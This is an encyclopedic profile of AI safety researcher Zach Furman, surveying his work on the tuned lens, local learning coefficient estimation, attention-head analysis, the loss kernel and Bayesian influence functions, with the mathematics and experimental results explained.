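# Zach Furman: career and research in singular learning theory

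## From aerospace to AI safety: Furman's career and collaborators

Zach Furman is an AI safety researcher who works on singular learning theory (SLT), a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn from data. AI safety aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Within that field, Furman studies what trained networks have learned and how their training data led them to learn it. Since 2023 Furman has worked with people at Timaeus, a non-profit research organisation, and at the University of Melbourne. Their joint papers cover measuring a trained network's complexity and tracing how data shapes the network. Furman also published an essay in 2026 on deep learning as a search for programs.

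### What singular learning theory studies

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts them at random values and adjusts them step by step to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network fits its data. Neural networks mostly don't have a single best setting of the weights with worse ones all around it. For example, a neuron might add up its weighted inputs and a constant, then output the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. If the sum is negative for every input in the data, the neuron is dead, meaning that it always outputs zero. Its outgoing weights multiply that zero, so they can take any value without changing the network's output. Its incoming weights can also change, as long as the sum stays below zero for every input. Each such freedom is a degeneracy, a direction in which the parameters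 can move without changing the model's behaviour to first order (for small steps, any change shrinks faster than the step itself). The mathematician Sumio Watanabe built singular learning theory (SLT) for models of this kind, in which different parameters can give the same behaviour.

Degeneracy makes the parameter count a poor measure of a network's complexity. A dead neuron with 100 incoming weights, 100 outgoing weights and one constant adds 201 parameters without affecting what the network computes. Live neurons of the same type are degenerate too, since doubling a neuron's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Engineers can prune a trained network by deleting weights, or distill it by training another network to reproduce its outputs. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) mention both techniques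 as signs that the information in a network is to some degree decoupled from its size. In Watanabe's theory, the learning coefficient replaces the parameter count in the formula for how well a model does on new data.

### Early work and the tuned lens

Furman came to AI safety from engineering. By their own account, they belonged to a university rocketry group and worked in the aerospace industry. In *Zachary Furman*, a profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology), Furman places the aerospace work "several years ago" and names no employer. The profile is undated, but Furman cites their own 2025 papers in it, so it probably dates from late 2025 or later. Furman mentions the aerospace work when comparing present methods of shaping a language model's behaviour to judging an aeroplane's safe cargo load by eye, which they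 say the industry would not accept.

By 2022 Furman was commenting on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Furman's first research paper appeared in March 2023. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) presented a way to read a language model's half-finished predictions. Furman is the fourth of its eight authors, and the title page lists Furman's affiliations as EleutherAI, an open research group that builds and studies language models, and Boston University. The Boston University affiliation does not prove that Furman earned a degree there, and Furman's first degree and the university that awarded it remain unconfirmed.

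The method itself is easy enough to follow. A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, passes text through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, layer $\ell$ takes a list of numbers, the hidden state $h_\ell$, and adds a correction to it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, which yields a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In 2020 a blogger who goes by nostalgebraist tried a shortcut called the logit lens, after the technical name for those scores. It applies the final step to a hidden state from the middle of the stack, as though the remaining layers were going to add nothing:

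$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

The result is a guess at what the model would predict if it had to stop at that layer. On the early model GPT-2, the guesses settled towards the final answer fairly steadily, layer by layer, but the method failed on other models. Belrose and colleagues found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top guess in more than half of the layers was often the input token. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the guesses also favoured some tokens over others, and this bias, measured against the model's final output, was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of two models from one family, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068 bits.

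There seemed to be two things wrong. The later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, in which case leaving it out hands the final step a hidden state unlike any that occurs in normal running. The layers also drift, in that the model may represent the same feature differently at different depths. The tuned lens corrects for both by fitting a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

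$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The fitting leaves the model frozen and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's own final prediction. If the researchers had fitted the lens to the true next word instead, it could have picked up information that the model does not have, and a good score would then have been weak evidence about the model.

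Belrose and colleagues tested this on models of up to 20 billion parameters, and the tuned lens had consistently lower prediction error than the logit lens and much less bias. They also ran a causal test, deleting from the model's hidden states the directions that most affect the lens. This tended to change the model's output disproportionately, so the lens relies on much the same features as the model does. They used the sequence of predictions from layer to layer to detect prompt injections (hostile instructions planted in the input text), often with near-perfect accuracy. A lens fitted to a base model also worked on a chat model built from it, with little loss and no further training.

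The tuned lens code is public, and researchers have used the method as a baseline for later ways of decoding hidden states. Furman's own published work moved to other topics, and in hindsight it makes sense that SLT might appeal to someone who had worked on a tool like this. The tuned lens reads the activity of one network at the particular parameters that training reached. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) point out that much of interpretability (research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained model) also relies on a single parameter setting, whose properties may be arbitrary details with no bearing on behaviour. This objection applies most strongly to methods that inspect raw weights. It probably applies less to the tuned lens, whose fitted matrix would absorb a simple change of coordinates.

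### Singular learning theory, Timaeus and Melbourne

In comments on LessWrong in August 2023, Furman called SLT the theory that had made deep learning least surprising to them. Large networks often have more parameters than training examples, and they can memorise data with random labels. Older statistical reasoning implies that such networks should fit their training data but fail on new data, yet they usually succeed on new data too. This success is less puzzling if degeneracy makes a network's effective complexity much lower than its parameter count. Furman's view is a fair judgement about which theory best fits the known facts, but it is not a test of the theory. Watanabe's results concern Bayesian learning, which weighs all possible parameters in the light of the data, whereas engineers train networks by following the loss downhill from one starting point. How far the results apply to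 networks trained this way is still an open question.

Much of the effort to bring SLT into AI safety began with Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, his mentor profile for the research training programme MATS, lists earlier work in algebraic geometry, mathematical logic, mathematical physics and, last, statistical learning theory. His background in algebraic geometry suits SLT, since Watanabe's proofs rely on a deep theorem from that field. Murfet also set out the research agenda that Timaeus took up.

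Planning for Timaeus began in June 2023, and the organization announced its launch that October. Jesse Hoogland, its co-founder and executive director according to MATS, has a background in physics. The announcement listed two other members of the founding team. Stan van Wingerden, a theoretical physicist by training and former chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm, was responsible for operations and finance. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London, was responsible for strategy and outreach. A $142,000 grant funded the launch.

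The founders first bet on what they called developmental interpretability. They thought that a network acquires its internal structure in phase transitions, relatively sudden reorganisations during training, and that researchers who could detect and understand these might catch dangerous capabilities or values as they form. They acknowledged that nobody knew how common such transitions were, or whether they would make a good target for alignment work. A sudden drop in the loss is not enough to establish that one has occurred, because other processes can produce the same curve. At the time, the evidence for phase transitions in SLT's strict sense came from small artificial networks.

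In the announcement, Timaeus listed Furman among its collaborators as an "independent AI safety researcher". In the same month the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes many small AI safety grants, awarded Furman $40,000. *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* describes the money as a six-month stipend for research on developmental interpretability and SLT in Murfet's group at Melbourne, with the aim of publishing at academic machine-learning conferences. The fund adds that such descriptions usually come from the applicants, so this one is probably close to Furman's own. Furman could have been independent while working in Murfet's group, since a researcher on a personal stipend can work with a university group without holding a post there.

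By February 2024, Furman listed Timaeus as an affiliation on the paper with Edmund Lau. Lau was at Melbourne's School of Mathematics and Statistics, with a student email address, and had led the work on the estimation method that he and Furman were now testing on much larger networks. Murfet was still at the university that spring, when Filan (2024) introduced him as a researcher there in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research.

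The conference papers promised under the grant were published, though it is hard to know how much of the work the stipend covered. ML Anthology lists three under *Furman, Zach*. The first, from 2025, is on the complexity measure itself. The second, also from 2025, applies a refined version of the measure to a language model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. The third, from 2026, is on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples. The same few people recur in the author lists. Murfet is on the first two papers, Hoogland is on the second and third, and Lau is on the first. Susan Wei, a statistician who had been working with Murfet on singular models since before Timaeus existed, is also on the first.

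In early 2025 Murfet left academia to become director of research at Timaeus. Furman seems to have moved into academia. In September 2025 Furman acknowledged support from the Melbourne Research Scholarship and the Rowden White Scholarship. The University of Melbourne gives the first to graduate research students, so Furman was very likely enrolled in a research degree there. The degree and supervisor are unconfirmed. Murfet would be the obvious guess for supervisor because of the 2023 grant, but had left the university months before Furman acknowledged the scholarships.

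Whether Furman still has a role at Timaeus is also unconfirmed. The loss kernel paper of October 2025 lists only the University of Melbourne as Furman's affiliation, but lists both Melbourne and Timaeus for co-first author Maxwell Adam. The March 2026 version of *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows the same pattern. Since Adam could list both, the omission suggests that Furman no longer held a formal position at Timaeus by late 2025. However, title pages are weak evidence about employment, and Hoogland is a co-author on both papers. The Future of Life Institute's site also lists only the University of Melbourne as Furman's organisation.

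## Measuring how complex a trained network is

Furman's first papers on SLT are about the local learning coefficient (LLC), a number that measures a trained network's complexity by how much its parameters can vary near their trained values without making the network perform much worse. The more they can vary, the less precisely they need to be specified to describe the network, and in that sense the network is simpler.

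### The local learning coefficient

Let $w^*$ be the trained parameters, and suppose that no nearby setting has a lower loss. Pick a small tolerance $\epsilon$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the nearby parameters whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. This volume shrinks as the tolerance shrinks, and the LLC, written $\lambda$, is the exponent that describes how fast:

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

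The exact law has an extra factor, a power of $-\log \epsilon$, which changes much more slowly. The loss here is the population loss, meaning the average over all the data the source could produce, not just the training set.

Furman and Lau illustrate the definition with two losses, each with two parameters. If the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the parameters within the tolerance fill a disc of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Its area is $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. The loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$ is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the parameters within the tolerance form a cross along the two axes. Inside the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the cross has an area of $8\epsilon^{1/4} - 4\epsilon^{1/2}$. The first term dominates for small $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the cross about 0.76, in a square of area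 4.

The exponent can also be interpreted in bits of information. Singling out half of a region takes one bit. Halving the tolerance halves the disc's area, so it takes one more bit. The cross keeps about 84% of its area, so it takes only a quarter of a bit. The LLC is therefore the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small.

When the loss curves upwards in every direction, as it does in the disc, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. In singular models it is never more than that and can be far less. Subtracting the directions in which the parameters can move freely does not reliably give the right value. Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023) show this in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* with the loss $(w_1 - 1)^2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)^4$, which is zero along the line $w_1 = 1$ and at the origin. On the line one parameter can move freely,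 and $\lambda = 1/2$. At the origin any movement raises the loss, so a count of free directions would make the origin the more complex solution. But the loss there grows only as the eighth power of the distance, so many nearby parameters have almost as low a loss, and $\lambda = 1/4$.

"Complexity" here means complexity for a particular model, which need not match how complicated the task is. Furman and Lau make the point with a model that has a single parameter $w$ between 0 and 1:

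$$f(x, w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$$

Suppose $f_1$ returns its input unchanged and $f_2$ looks up its answers in a random table. $f_2$ is far more complicated, yet its LLC is 1/16, while that of $f_1$ is 1/2. Furman and Lau acknowledge that the example is contrived. They argue that the parameters of a real network seem to act more like source code than like a dial between two predefined functions. They conjecture that the LLC might therefore reflect the complexity of neural networks in a sense that does not depend on the model.

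Watanabe proved that when a Bayesian learner has seen $n$ examples, its expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest achievable loss by about $\lambda/n$, with a remainder that shrinks faster than $1/n$. Here $\lambda$ is the smallest LLC among the best parameters. Lau, Murfet and Wei trained a network of 1.9 million parameters on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and estimated its LLC at about 1,000, which would put the excess loss at about 0.017. Using half the parameter count as $\lambda$ would put it at 15.5, but a model that rates all ten digits equally likely has a loss of only 2.3. The comparison is loose because Watanabe's proof does not cover ordinary training.

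### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure a volume directly in a space with 1.9 million dimensions. Lau, Murfet and Wei instead adapted a sampling method of Watanabe's. It starts from a probability distribution over the parameters near $w^*$, the localized posterior:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right\}$$

Here $L_n(w)$ is the average loss over the $n$ training examples. The first term favours parameters with low loss. The second penalises distance from $w^*$, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly. $\beta$ weakens the first term, and Watanabe's theory gives its value as $1/\log n$.

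The next step is to draw samples from this distribution by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The sampler starts at $w^*$ and repeatedly changes the parameters by

$$\Delta w = \tfrac{\eta}{2}\left[-n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w) + \gamma(w^* - w)\right] + \text{noise}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\eta$. The first part is an ordinary training step, which uses a small random batch of data to move downhill. The second part pulls the parameters back towards $w^*$. The noise keeps them from settling, so they wander through the region of low loss and, ideally, visit each part of it in proportion to its probability.

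The estimate is the average loss over this walk, minus the loss at $w^*$, times a scaling factor:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

The factor follows from the volume law. If $V(\epsilon)$ grows as $\epsilon^\lambda$, the volume at an excess loss close to $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda - 1}$. The posterior weights this volume by $e^{-n\beta\epsilon}$, which makes the average excess loss $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying by $n\beta$ recovers $\lambda$. With 1,000 examples, $n\beta$ is about 145, so the sampled average excess loss would be about 0.0069 in the disc and 0.0017 in the cross.

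In their preprint, Furman and Lau print the factor in front of the difference, which already contains $n$, as $1/\beta$, but the theory requires $\beta$. With a million examples, the printed formula would give values about 190 times too large. Their estimates agree with known values, so the mistake is almost certainly only in the text.

### Checking the estimates

Drawing small batches makes SGLD fast, but it removes the mathematical guarantee that the samples come from the right distribution. The evidence in 2023 was also thin, because Lau, Murfet and Wei could compare their estimates with true values only in models with two parameters. Even there, the estimates were sometimes far off. For one model with a true value of 0.25, SGLD gave 0.14 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Their stated aim was to order solutions correctly, with the more degenerate of two solutions getting the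 lower estimate, and on average they succeeded.

They thanked Furman, among others, for comments on the manuscript. In November 2023, Furman published the post *Learning coefficient estimation: the details*. The preprint by Furman and Lau, who are listed as equal contributors, followed in February 2024. It examined whether the estimates are numerically accurate and whether they stay accurate in large networks.

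Furman and Lau first tested whether small batches made SGLD's estimates less accurate. They compared it with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), an older sampler that computes each step from the whole dataset, then accepts or rejects the step in a way that corrects numerical errors. They ran both samplers on a small network of ReLU neurons (which output zero for negative sums), with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of twenty neurons. They generated the data from the network itself, so they knew the best parameters in advance. The two samplers gave almost identical estimates for every dataset size from 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD needed far less computation on the larger ones. This is good evidence that small batches don't make the estimates less accurate in such a network. However, both samplers' estimates rely on the same formula, so the comparison would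 not reveal an error in it.

For that, they needed networks with known learning coefficients. A deep linear network has layers but no nonlinear functions, so its layers multiply together into a single matrix. It computes a simple function, but many different sets of layers give the same product, which makes the geometry of its loss complicated. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi had recently derived an exact formula for the learning coefficient of these networks. For randomly chosen networks, the formula tends to give lower values as layers are added, even though the parameter count rises.

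Furman and Lau built about 550 deep linear networks at random, in six size classes from roughly 1,000 to 100 million parameters. The largest class had 54 networks, with up to 40 layers. The estimates closely followed Aoyagi's values across the whole range. They also did when $w^*$ came from an ordinary training run instead of being the known solution, which is closer to how researchers would use the method. The comparison is slightly weakened because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among the best parameters, while the sampler measures the LLC at whichever solution it starts from. Furman and Lau expected the two to be close but had no proof.

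The accuracy also depended on tuning. The largest networks needed five times as many steps as the smallest, and each step had to be 25 times smaller. Some runs became unstable and failed. Furman and Lau developed their tuning advice on networks where they could check the estimates. In other networks, researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the loss has stopped rising during sampling. If it is still rising, the estimate is probably too low.

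Another test rescaled the incoming and outgoing weights of a whole layer of ReLU neurons at once, in a way that leaves the network's output unchanged. Other researchers had shown in 2017 that this rescaling changes several measures of how flat the loss is, which makes it doubtful that they measure anything about the network's behaviour. The true LLC stays the same. Furman and Lau varied the rescaling factor over eight orders of magnitude, and their LLC estimates stayed the same within sampling error. To make this feasible, they adjusted the sampler's step size separately for each layer, using the factor they had chosen. In practice that factor would be unknown, and the sampler would have to learn the adjustment as it ran.

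Furman and Lau also tracked the LLC during training. Deep linear networks that start from small weights learn in jumps, and after each jump the matrix they compute has a higher rank (roughly, it handles one more independent pattern). The estimated LLC rose at each drop in the loss. Parameters during training are usually not at a minimum of the loss, so the estimator does not strictly apply to them. Furman and Lau avoided this problem by using the network's current outputs as the correct answers, which makes the current parameters a minimum.

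The main limit, which they acknowledge, is that accuracy in deep linear networks does not establish accuracy in nonlinear ones, and nearly all networks in use are nonlinear. At the time, nobody had calculated the learning coefficient of any deep nonlinear network, so there were no known values to check the estimates against. They thought progress on this had to wait for new mathematics.

### From preprint to conference paper

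These experiments appeared in a different paper, a preprint by Lau, Murfet and Wei. Its September 2024 revision added Furman and George Wang as authors and includes the comparison with MALA, the deep linear networks and the rescaling test, with the same number of networks in each size class. The revision also begins with the volume law, whereas the 2023 version defines the learning coefficient through an abstract integral. The finished work, *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025), was published at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics.

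The revision also extends the method to more realistic networks. The five authors trained the image classifier ResNet18 many times, varying settings such as the learning rate and batch size, and tracked the estimated LLC throughout. They also trained a small language model of 3.4 million parameters ten times. Its LLC estimates were stable across runs and equal to a small fraction of the parameter count. Neither network has a known LLC, so these experiments show that researchers can apply the estimator to such networks, but not that its values are correct. In the abstract, Lau and colleagues say that the LLC gives insight into how training choices "might influence" a network's effective complexity, which seems about right. They also call it a crucial tool for reconciling deep learning's complexity with the principle of parsimony, which is a stronger claim than these experiments support.

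The revision shows two other weaknesses. A few of the ResNet18 estimates came out negative or diverged, and the authors removed them by hand. A true LLC is always positive, and a negative estimate means that the sampler moved to parameters with a lower loss than $w^*$. The theory also has a gap. The definition considers only parameters inside a small ball around $w^*$, while the estimator uses the $\gamma$ term, which draws the sampler toward $w^*$ without a strict boundary. The authors conjecture that both give the same coefficient under suitable conditions on $\gamma$, but leave the proof to later work.

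### Attention heads and the refined LLC

An LLC for a whole network does not show which of its parts are complex. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, narrowed the measure in two ways. They measured a single component by letting the sampler move only that component's weights. They measured what a component had learned about one kind of data by computing the loss on that data alone. They could also do both at once. Furman is fourth of the five authors and is not among the three marked as equal contributors. Furman's individual contribution is unconfirmed. Wang and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025.

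They studied a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads, without the usual blocks of neurons between them. They trained it to predict the next token in ordinary text, measured all sixteen heads throughout training, and separately sorted them by behaviour. Two were induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is A, they predict B. Two were previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before, and one attended mostly to the current token. The rest were multigram heads, which memorise common sequences of tokens, including ones with gaps, such as "prevent … from".

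The heads' LLC curves were similar at first but separated during training. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves by shape with a standard clustering algorithm, and the groups matched the types of head. In the second layer, heads with a higher final LLC had memorised more sequences, while those with a lower one followed simple rules such as induction or closing brackets. This fits the idea that the LLC measures how long a description of a head needs to be, though sixteen heads is a small sample.

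By the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly the same LLC on general text, but one had a much higher LLC on computer code. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. To test this, they replaced each head's output with its average and looked at which of the network's predictions suffered most. For this head, they tended to involve punctuation and special characters, as predicted. The measurements on code also suggested that this head had formed several thousand training steps after the other induction head.

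Wang and colleagues then used the measure to look for heads that work together. They computed it on the predictions of a one-layer transformer, which can learn only simple sequences. Roughly 6,500 to 8,500 steps into a 50,000-step run, the LLC of the first layer's multigram heads began to fall on this data, as if these heads were losing information about simple sequences. They suspected that the heads had started to support the second layer instead. To test this, they took a second-layer head that closes brackets and cut off its input from the first layer's multigram heads. Late in training, this made the model clearly worse at closing nested brackets but had little effect on non-nested ones.

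These checks matter because the measurements are uncertain. Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the accuracy of LLC values in transformers, although they have reason to think the order of the heads is right. Most of their measurements also come from the middle of training, when the parameters are unlikely to be at a minimum. They needed the full curves to group the heads with confidence, because the final values alone were not enough. A simpler measure, based on the curvature of the loss at a single point, picked out some of the same stages and head types, but its curves were noisier and harder to read.

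## Finding which data points a model treats alike

An LLC describes a network, or one of its attention heads, with a single number, so it does not show which inputs the network handles in similar ways. In 2025 Furman co-wrote two papers that address this question using the same sampler. As SGLD moves the parameters around their trained values while keeping the loss low, the researchers record the loss on each data point separately and look for losses that rise and fall together.

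### The loss kernel

Adam and colleagues define the loss kernel as the covariance of two inputs' losses over the localized posterior:

$$K(z, z') = \mathrm{Cov}_w\left[\ell(z; w),\ \ell(z'; w)\right]$$

Here $\ell(z; w)$ is the loss on input $z$ when the parameters are $w$. If the covariance is positive, parameter changes that make the model worse on $z$ tend to make it worse on $z'$ too. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses gives a correlation between −1 and 1, which is easier to compare across inputs.

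Suppose a model has two parameters, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the sampler draws each independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.5. Inputs A and B both have loss $w_1^2$, and input C has loss $w_2^2$. The losses of A and B are identical, so their covariance is the variance of $w_1^2$. For a normal variable with mean 0, the variance of the square is twice the square of the variance, which gives $2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5$. The covariance of the losses of A and C is 0 because $w_1$ and $w_2$ are independent.

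Adam and colleagues prove a general version of the second result. If two tasks depend on separate sets of parameters, the total loss is a sum of two parts. The posterior is an exponential of that sum, so it splits into a product, and the two sets of parameters vary independently. Adam and colleagues add that real networks may not keep their mechanisms in separate weights. Inputs that share a parameter can also have zero covariance. For example, an input with loss $3 + w_1$ shares $w_1$ with A, but their covariance is 0 because A's loss rises equally whichever way $w_1$ moves.

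To estimate the kernel, the researchers run several SGLD chains from the trained parameters and discard the early steps. At each remaining step they compute the loss on every input they want to compare, which need not come from the training data. They then calculate the covariance between the losses for every pair of inputs. In their largest study they kept 7,500 parameter samples and computed losses on 10,000 images, which took three hours on four A100 graphics processors.

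Furman led the theoretical development and the definition of the kernel, Adam led the experiments, and Hoogland led the project and the writing. Part of the theory links the kernel to Watanabe's work. The covariance of an input's loss with itself is its variance. The sum of these variances over the training set estimates the singular fluctuation, which governs the gap between a Bayesian learner's errors on training data and on new data.

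### Testing the kernel on arithmetic and images

For a first test, Adam and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps around at 97, as a clock does at 12). Each task had its own set of tokens, to encourage the network to handle them separately. They computed the kernel for 10,000 inputs, half from each task. Covariances between inputs from different tasks were close to zero, while those between inputs from the same task were much larger. On a map that places correlated inputs near each other, the tasks formed two clusters, and divisions of zero formed a small third one. A single score per input, based on how the perturbations changed its loss, separated the tasks with an AUC of 0.931, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

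The theory predicts this for separate mechanisms, but nobody had worked out how the network does either task, so the researchers could not confirm that the mechanisms were separate. The separate tokens also gave each task its own input weights, which built in some of the separation.

They then studied Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The 1,000 ImageNet classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of categories. The kernel's map of 10,000 images split broadly into animals and objects, with fruit and vegetables in between. Dogs, primates, birds and insects each formed a separate region among the animals.

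Adam and colleagues measured the match with WordNet by taking each image's 30 nearest neighbours, excluding images with the same label. The neighbours were more likely than chance to share a WordNet category with the image, especially when the image's label was very specific. The effect was strongest for categories of medium breadth. They reported the results as curves and gave no overall score for the match.

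Leaving out images with the same label made sense because noise in the network's final layer can raise or lower the loss on all of them at once. Ten SGLD steps on an untrained network were enough to recover the labels perfectly. So a high correlation can come from shared sensitivity to a few output weights, even if the network has no shared way of recognising what is in the pictures. The WordNet structure does seem to come from learning, since the untrained network's map shows almost none of it once the same-label links are removed. Animals and things separate early in training, then dogs form a cluster, and finer groups follow.

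The kernel also depends on $\gamma$, the strength of the sampler's pull towards the trained parameters. An image's neighbours tend to share its colours when the pull is weak and its place in WordNet when the pull is strong. The kernel changed little among the higher values of $\gamma$ that the researchers compared, but someone without WordNet as a guide would have less basis for choosing between a high and a low value. Adam and colleagues say that the kernel shows correlation, not causation, and suggest using it to generate hypotheses for more targeted experiments.

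The variances alone may have a more immediate use in finding mislabelled images. The researchers trained another Inception-v1 with 1,000 mislabelled images. A network has to memorise such images to fit them, which should require unusually precise parameters and so make the loss on them vary more when the parameters are perturbed. The loss did vary more, with an average variance of 2.1 for mislabelled images and 1.1 for normal ones. Ranking images by this variance picked out the mislabelled ones with an AUC of 0.958.

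### From similarity to influence

The other paper uses the same covariances for training data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples. The direct way to measure an example's influence is to remove it and train again, but doing this for every example is far too expensive. A classical influence function instead estimates how some output $\phi$ of the model would change if example $i$ counted slightly more in training:

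$$\mathrm{IF}(z_i, \phi) = -\nabla\phi(w^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(w^*)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ gives the direction in which example $i$ pushes the parameters. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse converts the push into a shift of the minimum, which is large where the loss is nearly flat and small where it curves sharply. The gradient of $\phi$ then converts that shift into a change in the output.

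In a degenerate network, some directions have no curvature, such as those that change only a dead neuron's weights. Inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero in those directions, so the formula is undefined. Researchers usually handle this with damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. Size is another obstacle, since the Hessian of a network with two million parameters has about four trillion entries. EK-FAC, a leading approximation, treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with a combination of smaller matrices. This introduces errors that more data cannot remove, and the method covers only linear and convolutional layers.

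The Bayesian influence function (BIF) of Kreer and colleagues avoids the Hessian. It measures how the *average* of $\phi$ over the posterior changes when example $i$ counts slightly more. Giving the example more weight makes parameters with a high loss on it less probable. If $\phi$ tends to be high at those same parameters, its average falls. The exact rate is a covariance:

$$\mathrm{BIF}(z_i, \phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}_w\left[\ell_i(w),\ \phi(w)\right]$$

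When $\phi$ is the loss on another input, this is the loss kernel with its sign reversed. In the earlier example, if A and C are the training data, B is a new input, and no term keeps the parameters near their trained values, then giving A weight $b$ makes the posterior proportional to $e^{-b w_1^2 - w_2^2}$. The average loss on B is then $1/(2b)$. At $b = 1$, this loss falls at a rate of 0.5 as $b$ increases, which matches the covariance. The classical formula gives 0 because the best value of $w_1$ is 0 whatever weight A has.

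Which answer is more useful depends on how closely ordinary training resembles sampling from a posterior. If the resemblance is close, Kreer and colleagues expect the BIF to predict the effects of retraining. They show that the BIF approaches the classical formula as the training set grows, for models without degeneracy. In the localized version, $\gamma$ corresponds to the damping constant.

According to the paper's contribution statement, Furman helped develop the theory. Hoogland conceived the project and derived the local BIF, and Kreer led the experiments. Furman's role was therefore less central than in the loss kernel paper.

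### Retraining tests and costs

Kreer and colleagues compared the BIF with EK-FAC and two methods that need less compute, GradSim and TRAK. GradSim takes the inner product of two examples' loss gradients without correcting for curvature. TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections and then roughly corrects for curvature.

The main test used ResNet-9, an image classifier with about two million parameters, and the CIFAR-10 image dataset. The researchers retrained the network on 100 random subsets of the data and measured how well each method predicted the order of the losses on 10,000 test images. The BIF roughly matched EK-FAC, scoring slightly higher when they used fewer training images and slightly lower when they used more. Both consistently beat GradSim and TRAK, though TRAK might have done better if they had averaged it over several trained models, as its designers intended.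 The scores varied substantially across five repeats of the whole experiment. The researchers conclude that either the score is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples.

The BIF did worse on language. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, the BIF scored 0.110, against 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for GradSim, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.13. The BIF's score was the best from a wide search over sampling settings. They attribute the low score to the sampling, and GradSim's higher score supports this explanation. With a strong enough pull towards the trained parameters, the BIF's leading term becomes proportional to the GradSim score, so a well-sampled BIF should come close to GradSim's result. In their abstract, they report state-of-the-art results on predicting retraining, but this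 holds only for the image classifier.

EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF on ResNet-9, but on the largest Pythia models, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters, the BIF was about 100 times faster and used similar graphics memory. The Pythia comparison involved only 400 training sequences and 18 queries. EK-FAC becomes more competitive as the number of queries grows, because most of its running time goes to a preparatory step whose results can be reused. Retraining models of this size would have taken too much compute, so the speed comparison did not include a test of accuracy.

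The BIF can also relate individual tokens to each other with little extra computation. On Pythia-2.8B it linked "She" with the French "elle", and "3" with "three". But when the researchers looked for the training sequences that influenced a whole passage, neither the BIF nor EK-FAC found ones that made obvious sense to a human reader. The two methods sometimes give opposite results on whether an example helps or harms. When Inception-v1 was tested on a picture of a lemon, the BIF rated pictures of oranges as helpful and EK-FAC rated them as harmful. The researchers suggest that both could be right, since oranges may help a network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another.

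### Later tests and extensions

The BIF paper appeared at ICLR in 2026. The loss kernel paper seems to still be a preprint, and ML Anthology does not list it. No later research paper by Furman is confirmed, and others have led the follow-up work.

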